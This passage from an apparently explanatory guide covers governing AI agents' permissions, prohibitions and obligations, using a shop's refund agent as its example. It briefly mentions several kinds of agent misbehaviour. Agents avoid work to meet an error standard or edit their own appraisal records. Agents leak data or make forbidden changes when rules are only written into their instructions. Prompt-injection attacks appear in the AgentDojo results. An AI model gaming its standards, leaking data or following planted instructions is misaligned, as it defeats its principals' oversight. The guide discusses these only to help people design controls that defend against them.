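Sometimes the action itself can be made reversible. In an example from Zeltser's guide, an agent that removes phishing emails moves them to a quarantine instead of deleting them. An administrator can restore any it removed by mistake, so the agent can handle routine removals alone. The shop could similarly let its agent suspend accounts, since staff can lift a suspension. The shop would have to appraise the agent separately on suspensions and count the harm to honest customers locked out in the meantime.

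### Official guidance on limiting agents by risk

Official guidance is stricter than the break-even rule. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require prior human approval for high-impact actions. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when it needs approval. Until evaluation methods mature, they advise putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The break-even rule counts the savings from autonomy from the start, so it can permit actions that this guidance would not. The agencies' caution is reasonable because the calculation is only as good as the estimate of *p*, and they consider current evaluations weak.

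The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, uses the same three factors. It bases likelihood on features such as how complex the task is, how much freedom the agent has and whether it is exposed to outside systems. These are reasonable substitutes when nobody has tested the agent, but a measured error rate on the actual task is better evidence. The framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but elsewhere it describes agents that ask for approval only when a payment exceeds a set amount. The shop uses the second arrangement.

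The framework also includes a case from Dayos, an automation company that replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, such as diagnosing failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

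None of Dayos's three questions is about how often the agent is right. The company reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the agent was accurate enough to act alone on that 60%. The tiers do limit the damage from any mistakes, since everything the agent does alone is reversible.

### One level for the agent, or a table by action

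A principal can record its decisions as a single level for the whole agent or as a table with an entry for each action. Several published schemes take the first approach. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts systems into four scopes according to their power to act and the human oversight they get, starting with read-only systems that can't change anything without a person. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role:

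- Operator: the user directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
- Approver: the agent involves the user only when it can't proceed or needs a consequential action signed off.
- Observer: the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but can't otherwise influence it.

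An agent's autonomy is a design choice and need not rise with its capability, because a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step.

They also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own tests, then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. A certificate could help a company that has to work with agents it did not build, but it would be less useful to the shop, which needs a level for each action.

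Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by running it without help and then adding human involvement until its success rate passes a threshold. Although they separate autonomy from capability, this procedure measures how much help the agent needs, which is a question of competence. They don't specify a threshold, but the break-even rule can supply one. With perfect review, it would be 99% for large refunds and 92.5% for small ones.

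A single level for the whole agent still helps decide how much scrutiny the agent should get. The drug company MSD, another case in IMDA's framework, uses five levels to choose between a quick check, a standard impact assessment and a technical review. But a single level is too coarse to govern individual actions. Architecture & Governance's *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI* plausibly claims that many organisations start with one blanket permission and that this eventually leads to incidents.

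The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* partly fixes this by separating what an agent may do to data (read, write or both) from how independently it may act. Zeltser's guide goes further by giving each workflow its own row, with separate levels for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. An action in more than one of these groups gets the lowest of their levels. The row also lists an accountable person, the point at which someone can approve or reverse an action, the remaining risk, and the date or event that reopens the decision.

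A shorter version for the shop, using the four levels of autonomy from 0 (a human does it) to 3 (no human is involved), might look like this:

| Action | Level | Reason | Owner | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 3, for the customer who is asking | A wrong look-up changes nothing, but wide access could expose other customers' data | Head of customer service | 6 months |
| Reply to a customer | 3, with no promise of money beyond what the agent may pay alone | A promise may bind the shop | Head of customer service | 6 months |
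| Make a small refund | 3, up to a cumulative cap | Bound of 2.3%, below 7.5% | Head of finance | 3 months |
| Make a large refund | 1 | Bound of 4.9%, above 1% | Head of finance | 3 months |
| Close an account | 0 | Nobody can undo it | Head of customer service | No expiry |

Expiry dates make the shop review its evidence again even if nothing has gone wrong. Under default deny, a permission that nobody renews lapses, so forgetting causes inconvenience instead of danger. The prohibition on closing accounts has no expiry date for the same reason. Zeltser would also reopen a decision after a significant change of model.

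### The objection that autonomy is not a single scale

Some researchers reject numbered levels of autonomy altogether. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) cites a US Defense Science Board task force that urged the Pentagon to abandon its debate over how to define the levels. A mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and people and machines can divide the work differently in each. It isn't always clear which of two arrangements is "higher". A single number also doesn't show any gap between a machine's self-direction and its self-sufficiency.

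A table with a row for each action addresses much of this, because nobody has to combine its levels into a single score for the agent. The table keeps the evidence of competence separate from the permission, so a reader can see when the agent is allowed to do more, or less, than the evidence supports.

The table is still open to another of their criticisms, that automating one task changes the work around it. The shop's decision about small refunds can affect its entry for large ones. Staff who no longer see small claims may lose their feel for what a dishonest customer sounds like, and then catch a smaller share *d* of the bad claims among the large ones. A principal that hands over one task should therefore measure again how well people do the tasks they have kept.

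### Whether competence is enough for authority

A more basic objection is that competence never justifies authority by itself, because it also matters who answers for a decision and whether the agent has any standing to make it. The cases people cite for this are often about risk. Bradshaw and colleagues describe NASA's early Mars rovers, which never fully used their abilities because engineers feared the consequences of a failure and directed them closely from Earth. They present this as relying too little on a machine, and it may have been, but the break-even rule also requires a nearly perfect record when a mistake could end a mission.

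Even if the refund agent could identify fraudsters without error and the shop could reverse a closure, there would still be reasons not to let it close accounts alone. A customer who loses an account may be owed a decision by someone who can hear their side and be made to justify the decision. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that only people bear responsibility for consequences and that only people decide how to delegate authority. IMDA adds that people should not give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. A clerk who may not approve large refunds therefore can't authorise the agent to make them, however good it is at making them.

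Defenders of competence-based limits can reply that competence is necessary even if it isn't sufficient. Accountability and legitimacy may then rule out some of what a competent agent could do, but they never justify giving an agent a task it does badly. However, how much competence is necessary depends on the stakes and on who else could act in time. NASA designed its Remote Agent software for distant spacecraft because signals took too long for people on Earth to respond to urgent problems, and in that position a mediocre agent may be better than none.

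With that qualification the reply seems right, but it concedes most of the objection. A test result can be enough to refuse a permission, but granting one also requires someone with the authority to do so to accept responsibility for the consequences. This is why the shop's table has an owner for each action. The owner is accountable only in name without the power to stop the agent and enough understanding of its work to know when to stop it.

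It is less clear whether legitimacy can be traded against savings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) treats technical feasibility, economic viability, and legal and ethical legitimacy as demands that every design trades off. On that view, a large enough saving might justify closing accounts with nobody accountable. The shop would be wise to treat legitimacy as a fixed limit, because the shop would get the savings and its customers would suffer the harm. Its estimate of *L* has the same bias, since it includes what the shop loses on a wrong refund but omits the harm to a customer whose account is wrongly closed.

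## Writing permissions and prohibitions

The shop's table gives each action a level, a reason and an owner, but a payment system can't apply an entry such as "3, up to a cumulative cap". Someone has to turn each row into a rule exact enough for software to apply consistently.

### The parts of a rule

A complete permission or prohibition states who it applies to, which action and resource it covers, under what conditions, and when it starts and ends. Leaving a part out of a permission makes it broader. For example, "The refund agent may make refunds" allows refunds of any amount, on anybody's order, indefinitely. A prohibition with a part missing forbids more, which is usually the less harmful mistake.

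Cedar, a rule language that Amazon Web Services uses in its own products, has nearly the same structure. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) divides a rule into an effect (permit or forbid), a scope (who, which action, which resource) and optional conditions, which can include the time. In Cedar, the "principal" is whoever makes the request, which in the shop's case is the agent, not the shop.

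Programmers often write such limits into the application. Cutler and colleagues object that limits written this way are easy to get wrong, hard to audit, and impossible to change without changing the program. Putting the limits in the agent's written instructions is even worse, because the model that reads strangers' messages would then be enforcing its own limits. Telling the agent the rules still helps, since it will waste fewer attempts on things it can't do.

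### When no rule applies

No list of rules covers every action, so the principal also has to choose whether to forbid actions that no rule mentions (default deny) or allow them (default allow). AOPL, a policy language that Gelfond and Lobo designed in 2008, distinguishes two types of compliance that correspond to these defaults. *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) sets out the definitions. An action complies strongly if the policy implies that it is permitted, which is the condition for acting under default deny. It complies weakly if the policy doesn't imply that it is forbidden, which is enough under default allow.

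Default deny suits limits based on competence because an action nobody thought to list is usually untested. With no test cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 100%, as it is for the shop's account closures. If the payment supplier adds a gift-card function, the refund agent shouldn't be able to use it until the shop has tested the agent on it.

People report a gap in a default-deny policy because it blocks useful work, but a gap in a default-allow policy may go unnoticed until the agent has done damage. Default allow is reasonable where the useful actions are too varied to list and the worst outcome would do little harm, as when a coding agent works without a network connection on a disposable copy of a program. A few prohibitions may be enough in such cases.

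Even under default deny, an error in a prohibition can let a forbidden action through. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error during evaluation. This is safe when the rule is a permission, but an ignored prohibition no longer blocks anything. Cedar's validator catches most such errors in advance, but it is still safer to write a limit as a condition of the permission than as a separate prohibition.

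### One rule in five languages

One example is the rule that the refund agent may not refund more than $50 unless a member of staff has approved it. The versions of the rule below are simplified where the original notation is long.

KAoS describes a class of actions and then forbids the whole class:

```
class UnapprovedLargeRefund:
    a kind of LargeRefund
    performedBy: RefundAgent
    approvedBy: nobody
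prohibition P1:
    controls: UnapprovedLargeRefund
    priority: 1
```

The classes come from an ontology, a formal vocabulary that records which classes belong to which others, so a rule about a broad class covers every narrower class inside it. The real notation is much longer. In *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues print the ban on unencrypted messages from a headquarters as a full page of markup. They note that the markup is meant for computers and that people use a graphical editor instead.

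Rei also works over ontologies. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, have built a successor for language-model agents, AgenticRei, which would express the shop's rule as a prohibition, a permission and a priority between them:

```
Prohibition A: actor RefundAgent; action MakeRefund;
               constraint IsLargeRefund
Permission B:  actor RefundAgent; action MakeRefund;
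               constraints IsLargeRefund, HasStaffApproval
Priority:      B over A
```

AOPL has strict rules and rules that hold "normally", meaning that they allow exceptions:

```
d1(R): normally ¬permitted(refund(R)) if large(R)
d2(R): normally permitted(refund(R)) if large(R), approved(R)
prefer(d2(R), d1(R))
```

Deleting "normally" from the prohibition would remove the exception, because in AOPL a strict rule always overrides a conflicting "normally" rule, as *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) notes. The effect of a strict rule depends on the software that reads it. In the planning system of *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), a plan that breaks a strict prohibition incurs a penalty but remains possible. That may suit an agent that has to weigh rules against an emergency, but the shop wants the payment refused.

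In Cedar, with amounts in cents, the rule could be a prohibition:

```
forbid(principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
       action == Action::"MakeRefund", resource)
when { context.amountCents > 5000 }
unless { context.staffApproved };
```

If a request arrives without an amount, this rule produces an error, Cedar ignores it, and any broader permission to make refunds takes effect. Turning the rule into a permission closes the gap, because a request without an amount then matches nothing:

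```
permit(principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
       action == Action::"MakeRefund", resource)
when { context.amountCents <= 5000 || context.staffApproved };
```

Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine, expresses the same permission as two alternatives, with the default written out:

```
default allow := false
allow if {
    input.agent == "refund-agent"
    input.action == "make-refund"
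    input.amount_cents <= 5000
}
allow if {
    input.agent == "refund-agent"
    input.action == "make-refund"
    input.staff_approved
}
```

| Language | What it can express | What it lacks or leaves to other software |
|---|---|---|
| KAoS | Rules over classes of actors and actions; duties and waivers | A form that people can comfortably read without an editor |
| AgenticRei | Rules over classes; duties attached to permissions; dispensations; a stated priority between two rules | Still a prototype, which simulates the checking of credentials |
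| AOPL | Strict rules and rules with exceptions; duties and dispensations | Needs a formal description of the agent's surroundings first |
| Cedar | Permissions and prohibitions with conditions on attributes and groups | Duties; memory of earlier requests; any answer besides yes or no |
| Rego | Permissions and prohibitions with conditions on the request | A built-in construct for duties |

Joshi and colleagues accept that Cedar and Rego can handle the paper's simplest example, in which any agent may read a public document and none may delete a user record. They consider health records a harder case. In AgenticRei, one prohibition on reading protected health information covers treatment plans, genetic tests and any type later added to the ontology as a subclass. In Cedar or Rego, they argue, the policy writer must list every type or keep a separate list up to date, and any forgotten type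 is unprotected.

This overstates the difference, at least for Cedar. Cedar rules can refer to groups, and groups can contain other groups, so one rule can forbid reading anything in a "health information" group. Somebody has to add each new type of record to the group, just as somebody has to declare each new subclass in the ontology. Under default deny, a type left out of the group is exposed only if a broader permission covers it. The ontology is more helpful when several organisations share a vocabulary that others maintain, as hospitals do.

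A more serious limitation is that these engines evaluate each request in isolation. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, objects that they keep no record of what an agent did earlier in a session, return only yes or no, and can't directly state that one agent has another's authority minus certain powers. The shop's cap on small refunds requires a count to 100, which neither Cedar nor Rego can keep by itself. The shop's own software can keep the count and supply it with each request. Tallam argues that supplying session history this way harms both correctness and speed, which seems right for long histories but too pessimistic for a single counter.

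Either production engine could handle the shop's permissions. In its developers' own tests on three sample applications, Cedar reached decisions 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. The main reason to use the richer languages is to express duties, which the shop will also need.

### Competence as a condition

The most direct way to include competence in a rule is to make the permission depend on the recorded appraisal. For small refunds, the shop's record lists the task class, the model version, the version of the agent's instructions, the date and the upper bound of 2.3%. The rule can then require that the running model match the one in the record, that the appraisal be less than three months old and that the bound be at most 7.5%.

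It helps to keep the 2.3% in the record, since it changes whenever the shop tests again, and the 7.5% in the rule, since it depends only on what reviews and errors cost. If the supplier replaces the model overnight, the record no longer matches the model, so the permission lapses without anyone having to withdraw it.

The agent must not be able to edit its own record. A condition on that record should only suspend or restore a permission that a named person has already granted. If the shop wrote that the agent may pay large refunds alone whenever the bound is 1% or less, that permission would take effect automatically after about 300 clean cases, without anyone having accepted responsibility for it. The shop therefore requires staff approval for large refunds whatever the record shows, and its head of finance would have to sign a new rule to change that.

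An amount limit is a cruder way to reflect competence. It keeps the agent inside the task class that the shop tested and caps the loss from one mistake, and any engine can check it. But a limit of "$50" doesn't record the evidence behind it, so it stays in force after that evidence is out of date.

Amount limits also tend to drift upwards. Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep" in financial firms, which gradually relax confirmations and raise thresholds until a system with dangerous powers is still governed as lightly as it was in its pilot. They propose putting the threshold into the policy, so that raising it becomes a recorded change that someone must authorise. Their own example does this only partly, because it forbids an agent to execute "high-value" payments without approval but gives no figure. Other software labels each payment before the rule is applied, so anyone who can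 change the labelling can change the agent's authority without editing the rule. The figure should be in the rule itself, or in a record under the same control.

Expiry dates require even less to implement, just a clock. They don't respond to events, so an agent whose model changed on the second day of a three-month permission would keep the permission for nearly three more months. They are most useful as a backstop for changes that nobody recorded, such as a gradual shift in what customers ask for.

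*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) bases permissions partly on a trust threshold. Its system, AgentCap, sits between a language-model agent and its tools and issues a short-lived token for each call it approves. In the sample banking policy, an agent may send money only if its trust score is at least 0.8, it already holds a token for checking the balance, and it declares that it is paying a bill or sending a payment. The token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. AgentCap also rejects a recipient whose name appears only in untrusted text, such as an email the agent has read.

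The trust score *t* runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.8. With the default settings, a normal outcome raises it to *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*), and an anomaly cuts it to 0.7*t*. Anomalies are refused requests and completed calls that the surrounding system labels anomalous. From the starting score, three anomalies in a row lower *t* to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. The agent can no longer change anything after the second anomaly, and it loses all its permissions after the third.

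A single anomaly is enough to stop the agent from sending money, and recovery is slow. Each normal outcome shrinks the gap between the score and 1 by 1%. For the score to rise from 0.56 back to 0.8, the gap has to shrink from 0.44 to 0.20. That takes 79 normal outcomes, the smallest *n* for which 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.20.

However, the score has serious gaps as a measure of competence. A new agent starts at the level required for sending money, before anyone has evidence of how well it performs. Wrong answers lower the score only if someone detects and labels them. If the refund agent paid 400 small refunds, 4 of them wrong, and nobody flagged the errors, its score would rise to about 0.996. If staff did flag the errors, an agent that made one in every hundred actions would have a score below 0.8 for about 70 of those actions, even though the shop's break-even rule allows an error rate of 7.5%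 on small refunds.

The score mostly reflects whether the agent stays within its rules, so it is a sensible extra safeguard, particularly against a hijacked agent. The shop would still need an appraisal to know whether the agent pays the right people.

AgentCap defended well against hijacking. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks with 949 planted attacks, the attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1% for GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero for GPT-5.4. The completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by 3 to 12 percentage points on AgentDojo and a second benchmark. Each figure comes from a single run. The tests measured the whole system, so they don't show how much the trust threshold contributed.

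### The refund agent's permissions in full

The shop's policy combines an appraisal condition, amount limits and expiry dates. In every rule below, "who" is the refund agent.

```
DEFAULT: deny

PERMIT look-up
  action:   read an order
  resource: orders of the customer in this conversation
  period:   1 Oct 2026 to 31 Mar 2027

PERMIT reply
  action:   send a message
  resource: the customer in this conversation
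  if:       the message promises no money, or only a refund
            that "small refund" would allow
  period:   1 Oct 2026 to 31 Mar 2027

PERMIT small refund
  action:   make a refund
  resource: an order of the customer in this conversation
  if:       amount is above $0 and at most $50
    and     the money goes to the card that paid for the order
    and     refunds on this order, with this one, total at most $50
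    and     refunds to this customer in the last 30 days,
            with this one, total at most $100
    and     fewer than 100 small refunds since the last staff check
    and     appraisal "small refunds" names the model and the
            instructions now in use
    and     appraisal "small refunds" has a bound of at most 7.5%
  period:   1 Oct 2026 to 31 Dec 2026

PERMIT approved refund
  action:   make a refund
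  resource: an order of the customer in this conversation
  if:       amount is above $0 and at most $500
    and     the money goes to the card that paid for the order
    and     staff have approved this order and this amount
  period:   1 Oct 2026 to 31 Dec 2026

FORBID close account
  action:   close an account
  resource: any account
  period:   no end date
```

The "approved refund" rule also covers refunds under $50, so that staff can approve a $20 refund that would exceed the cap on an order. This also means that if the model changes, the agent can still propose small refunds to staff, though it can no longer pay them alone.

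Default deny already forbids closing accounts, but the last rule protects against someone later giving the agent too broad a permission, such as "manage accounts". In an engine like Cedar, where prohibitions always override permissions, the agent still couldn't close an account.

The condition on replies is the weakest part of the policy because software can't reliably tell whether a friendly paragraph makes a promise. It can reliably compare an amount with $50, so the shop could have the agent enter any amount in a separate field and insert it into a fixed sentence. The rest of the message could still contain a promise in other words.

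### Passing on no more than one has

When several people write rules for the same agent, or the agent passes work to others, authority should only decrease from each level to the one below.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe a system from their employer, the data company Redpanda, that uses two policies. Whoever is responsible for the data writes an owner policy, and a separate agent policy applies to one agent. Only the owner policy can permit anything. The agent policy can add conditions, lower caps, or turn a "yes" into "wait for a decision" or "no". Because every added restriction leaves the set of allowed actions the same or smaller, they prove, under stated assumptions, that the two policies together allow nothing that the owner policy alone would not. The proof doesn't cover new permissions in the owner policy,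 which can expand the set of allowed actions, and it can't show that the owner policy sets the limits the owner intended.

At the shop, the head of finance sets the $50 ceiling. If the customer service team lowers the limit to $20 during the January sales, the agent may pay up to $20. If the team writes $80 by mistake, the limit remains $50.

When one agent delegates to another, AgentCap requires the sub-agent's token to cover the same action and resource as the original. The token may allow no more calls and last no longer than the original, and it must permit fewer further delegations, so every chain ends. Tallam defines the authority at the end of a chain as the intersection of everything its members hold, excluding whatever has expired. An intersection can also narrow the resource, so the refund agent could let a helper read a single order, whereas an AgentCap token would cover the full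 range of orders. UMBC ebiquity's *Rei Ontology Specifications, Ver 2.0* (2007) already provided messages for both delegating and revoking authority.

Narrowing limits a sub-agent's authority but does not ensure its competence. If the refund agent handed small refunds to a helper running on a cheaper model, the helper could hold the same permission and still satisfy the subset rule. But the 2.3% bound came from tests of a different model. The rule should therefore check the appraisal of whichever agent makes the payment, and the helper should receive no permissions until it has its own appraisal.

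### Two common faults

Agents often hold credentials that give them much more access than their task requires. Millstone and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to summarise one engineering project but has a credential that can read many. A person with the same access would normally open only that project, while an agent can go through every record the credential covers. Similarly, the shop's payment key may allow full refunds on any order. The shop's policy limits what the agent can do with the key, but the shop should also ask the payment company for a more limited key, in case something bypasses the policy.

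Redpanda's tests suggest that written instructions are a poor substitute for limits enforced by the system. In 3,621 trials on simulated business systems, agents with data-handling instructions alone leaked protected data or made a forbidden change in 57.6% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the system also enforced the rules. Enforcement reduced the share of requests that agents fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%, though some of the requests fulfilled without it had involved leaks. Completion of work that was both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points. Redpanda was testing its own design on simulated systems, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real ones.

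Rules that name only a tool are an equally common problem when the harm depends on the tool's arguments. "The agent may use the refund tool" permits both a $12 refund to the customer and a $500 refund to a stranger's card. The shop's rules therefore limit the amount, the order and the destination. Leaving one argument unrestricted can be enough for an attack to succeed, and some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o under AgentCap used arguments that the policy hadn't restricted.

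Rules about what a tool may return also need a description of the data it returns. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers had such a description. Some tools are too general for any rule about their arguments to work well. If the refund agent could run arbitrary commands on the order database, the shop would have to anticipate every harmful command. The shop would do better to replace that tool with one that looks up a single order.

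## Writing obligations and performance standards

An agent can stay within its permissions and still fail its principal by doing nothing. The refund agent could leave every customer unanswered without breaking any of the shop's permissions or prohibitions. Obligations cover what the agent must do, but they are harder to enforce, because software can block a payment but can't make a language model write a letter. Whoever writes an obligation therefore has to decide how people will find out that the agent missed it, and what happens then.

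### The parts of an obligation

A complete obligation states who owes it, what triggers it, what act it requires, by when, to whom, and what happens if the agent doesn't comply. "The refund agent must explain its refusals" omits the deadline, the recipient, and the consequence. A complete version is "When the refund agent refuses a refund, it must send the customer the reason within four hours; otherwise, the case goes to staff." Without a deadline, the agent is never late, so nobody can show that it has broken the rule. Naming the recipient helps because that person is often the first to notice a missed duty.

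The required act also needs an end point that a computer can recognise. In *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a 2012 mailing-list thread from the standards body OASIS, one contributor notes that a duty to send an email could require only that the message be queued, that it has left, or that the recipient has returned a digitally signed acknowledgement. The shop counts an explanation as given once its mail system has sent the message, which is easy to check but doesn't show that the customer received it.

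### Single acts, lasting conditions and standards

An obligation can require a single act, a lasting condition or a result over many cases, and the check is different for each.

| Kind | Example | Breach | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single act | Send the reason for a refusal within four hours | The deadline passes without a message | The trigger starts a timer, and a record of the message stops it |
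| Lasting condition | Keep card numbers out of the conversation log | The log contains a card number at any time | Software scans the log at intervals |
| Performance standard | Keep the error rate on small refunds below a limit | The rate over the period exceeds the limit | Staff recheck a random sample |

A lasting condition can fail and recover between two checks, so the interval between them limits what the principal can know. If the shop scans its log every hour, a card number could remain in it for most of an hour before anyone finds it.

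Performance standards are harder to verify because no single case can violate them. Suppose a principal requires an error rate below 1% a month and rechecks 300 random cases. If there are no errors, the 95% upper bound is just under 1%, so the agent has shown that it meets the standard. If there are seven or more, the principal can be fairly sure that it doesn't, since an agent with a 1% error rate would make that many only about 3% of the time. With one to six errors, the principal can't be confident either way. Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would make no errors in 300 cases only 22% of the time.

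The principal has to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. If a permission depends on the standard, the agent should get the permission only if the evidence shows that it meets the standard. To get its money back from the agent's supplier, the principal will probably have to prove a breach.

The shop can set a looser standard for small refunds, because its break-even error rate is 7.5%. Staff already recheck a sample whenever the agent reaches its cap of 100 small refunds, and the shop can pool these samples until it has 100 rechecked cases for the month. Two errors in 100 put the upper bound on the error rate at 6.2%, while three put it at 7.6%, just over the break-even rate, so the shop allows two. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would miss this standard by chance in about 8% of months, or roughly one month a year.

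An agent can also meet an error standard by avoiding work. If it refuses every doubtful claim or hands it to staff, it will make few wrong refunds. The shop therefore also has to count wrongful refusals and hand-overs. The shop has no limit for wrongful refusals yet, and staff should recheck a sample of refusals for a month before it sets one.

### Duties that come with a permission

Some duties arise only because the agent has used a permission. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, an agent may install software on a managed computer, but it must then notify the chief information security officer. A simplified version in AgenticRei would be:

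```
Obligation N:  actor AnyAgent; action Notify;
               owed to SecurityOfficer
Permission I:  actor AnyAgent; action InstallSoftware;
               constraint IsManagedHost; provision N
```

The "provision" attaches the duty to the permission. When an agent tries to install something, AgenticRei intercepts the call, finds the permission and allows the installation. It adds the text of the duty to the result the agent receives and registers the duty with a deadline. If the agent hasn't fulfilled the duty by then, AgenticRei escalates, which could mean alerting a person.

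Fulfilling the duty depends on the agent, even though registering it doesn't. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on deadlines and later audits to catch failures, but by the time an alert goes out, the software is already on the computer. Another weakness is that their printed rules contain no machine-readable deadline. In a second example, a payments agent must report certain transactions to the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau within 15 days, but the 15-day limit appears only in a comment, so someone could change the working deadline without changing the rule.

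Joshi and colleagues are also working on proof of discharge. The security officer's system would issue a signed receipt, which AgenticRei would store with the duty. A single query could then list every duty from the past month with its deadline and receipt.

They claim that existing engines, including Cedar, Rego and XACML, an access-control standard, handle only permissions and prohibitions. For XACML, the claim is wrong as stated. Version 3.0, published by OASIS, includes obligations. One of its worked examples lets a physician write to a patient's medical record provided that the patient gets an email. The component that controls access must refuse the request unless it understands and can discharge every attached obligation. XACML can also attach a duty to a refusal, such as alerting staff to a blocked payment. The 2024 draft of version 4.0 keeps obligations, though it changes how they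 are written in policies.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Joshi and colleagues claim more narrowly that XACML's obligations are instructions to the enforcing component and that nothing manages them afterwards. This is much closer to the truth. The duty falls on the enforcing component, which controls access, and not on the agent. The standard doesn't define the required acts, so the people who write the policy and those who run the enforcing component must agree on what each one means. Another message on the OASIS mailing list points out that the component that evaluates the policy cannot detect whether the enforcing component failed to carry out a duty.

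For a duty that software can carry out immediately, XACML's approach is safer, because access depends on the duty. It doesn't suit a duty to report on a payment, since the report has to come after the payment, and AgenticRei's tracking is more useful there. A principal should make a duty a condition of the permission whenever it can be carried out before the permitted action, as with a duty to ask a person for approval, and use deadlines and alerts for the rest. The shop can make the grounds for a refund a required field in the payment request, so that a refund without them won't go through.

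### Waiving a duty

The payments example also includes a dispensation, which releases the agent from filing a report when the other party counts as an "exempt person" under US banking rules. A separate statement gives the dispensation priority over the duty, so the engine applies the dispensation when the two conflict. The dispensation covers only the report, so the agent still needs a treasury officer's approval for a high-value payment.

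A dispensation should depend on facts that the agent can't set. Under the shop's dispensation for customers on the phone with staff, an agent that recorded who was on the phone could excuse itself from writing to anyone, so the shop takes this information from its telephone system. (Software can also waive duties, as Kaa, the part of KAoS that adjusts autonomy, does when it suspends one.)

### From a written rule to concrete duties

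People usually write duties in ordinary language, and someone has to work out what they require in each situation. Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, describe software that does this for a language-model assistant in a car. Under one of the rules in their example, turning on the air conditioning requires the assistant to close windows that are open more than 20%. A language model translates the rule once into a form that ordinary software can run, roughly as follows:

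```
when:  the agent turns on the air conditioning
read:  the position of each window
if:    position > 20
then:  the agent must close that window
```

Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. If the agent proposes only to turn on the air conditioning, the software finds two duties: to close the driver's window and to close the passenger's. It calculates what the agent still owes as

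owed = required − (already done ∪ already proposed)

and gives the agent the exact commands that are missing. The software applies the rules to the state that the car would be in after the proposed actions. If the agent had also proposed opening every window to 50%, it would have had to close all four. Once the agent adds the missing commands to its proposal, it owes nothing more.

The translation also resolves ambiguities in the original wording. "Close all windows if they are open more than 20%" could mean that if one window is open too far, all of them must be closed, including the rear one at 10%. A language model made these choices, so a person should check them before anyone relies on them. Read literally, the formula would cancel the duty to close a window that a passenger had reopened after the agent closed it. It treats closing a window as a single act, but the rule is presumably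 meant to keep the windows closed while the air conditioning runs.

Bouchekir and colleagues entered their system in a contest called CAR-bench, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. The organisers tested it on 30 hidden tasks, with three tries at each:

| Measure | With the added checks | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A single try succeeds | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| At least one of three tries succeeds | 80.0% | 66.7% |
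| All three tries succeed | 53.3% | 50.0% |

On the last measure, which matters most for reliability, the improvement is one task out of 30 and could easily be due to chance. The system also ran 25 other checks, including one that blocks identifiers the agent has made up, so the results don't show how much the calculated duties contributed. With the checks, each try used 362,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) instead of 82,000, and each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, which is a long wait for a driver.

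The system did best on tasks that tested whether the agent admitted that something was unavailable. It succeeded in all three tries on 70% of these tasks, compared with 40% of tasks with ambiguous requests. Software could check that the agent had asked the driver a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. Precise duties help most when software can look up the facts that trigger them.

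### Duties that make up for limited competence

Extra duties can make it reasonable to use an agent that isn't good enough to work without them. Frequent reports, for example, reduce the damage from a repeated mistake. If a flaw made every small refund wrong, a report after every 25 refunds would let staff who read it promptly notice the problem after a loss of about $1,000, instead of the $4,000 the cap allows.

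Requiring reasons can help reviewers catch more errors, but a fluent explanation can make a bad decision look sound. The shop should ask for facts that staff can check, such as the delivery date and the returns clause that applies, instead of a general justification.

A duty to hand over when conditions change keeps the agent within the conditions of its appraisal. This duty shouldn't rely only on the agent's own doubts, because agents tend to be overconfident. Other software can detect more dependable triggers, such as an order under new returns terms or a message in a language the trial didn't include. The shop can still tell the agent to hand over whenever it is unsure, as long as nothing important depends on that instruction.

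### Duties that an agent cannot meet

Bradshaw and his colleagues on KAoS hold that an agent's obligations should stay within its permissions and abilities. An agent required to do something forbidden will break a rule whatever it does, and an agent required to do something beyond its abilities will fail.

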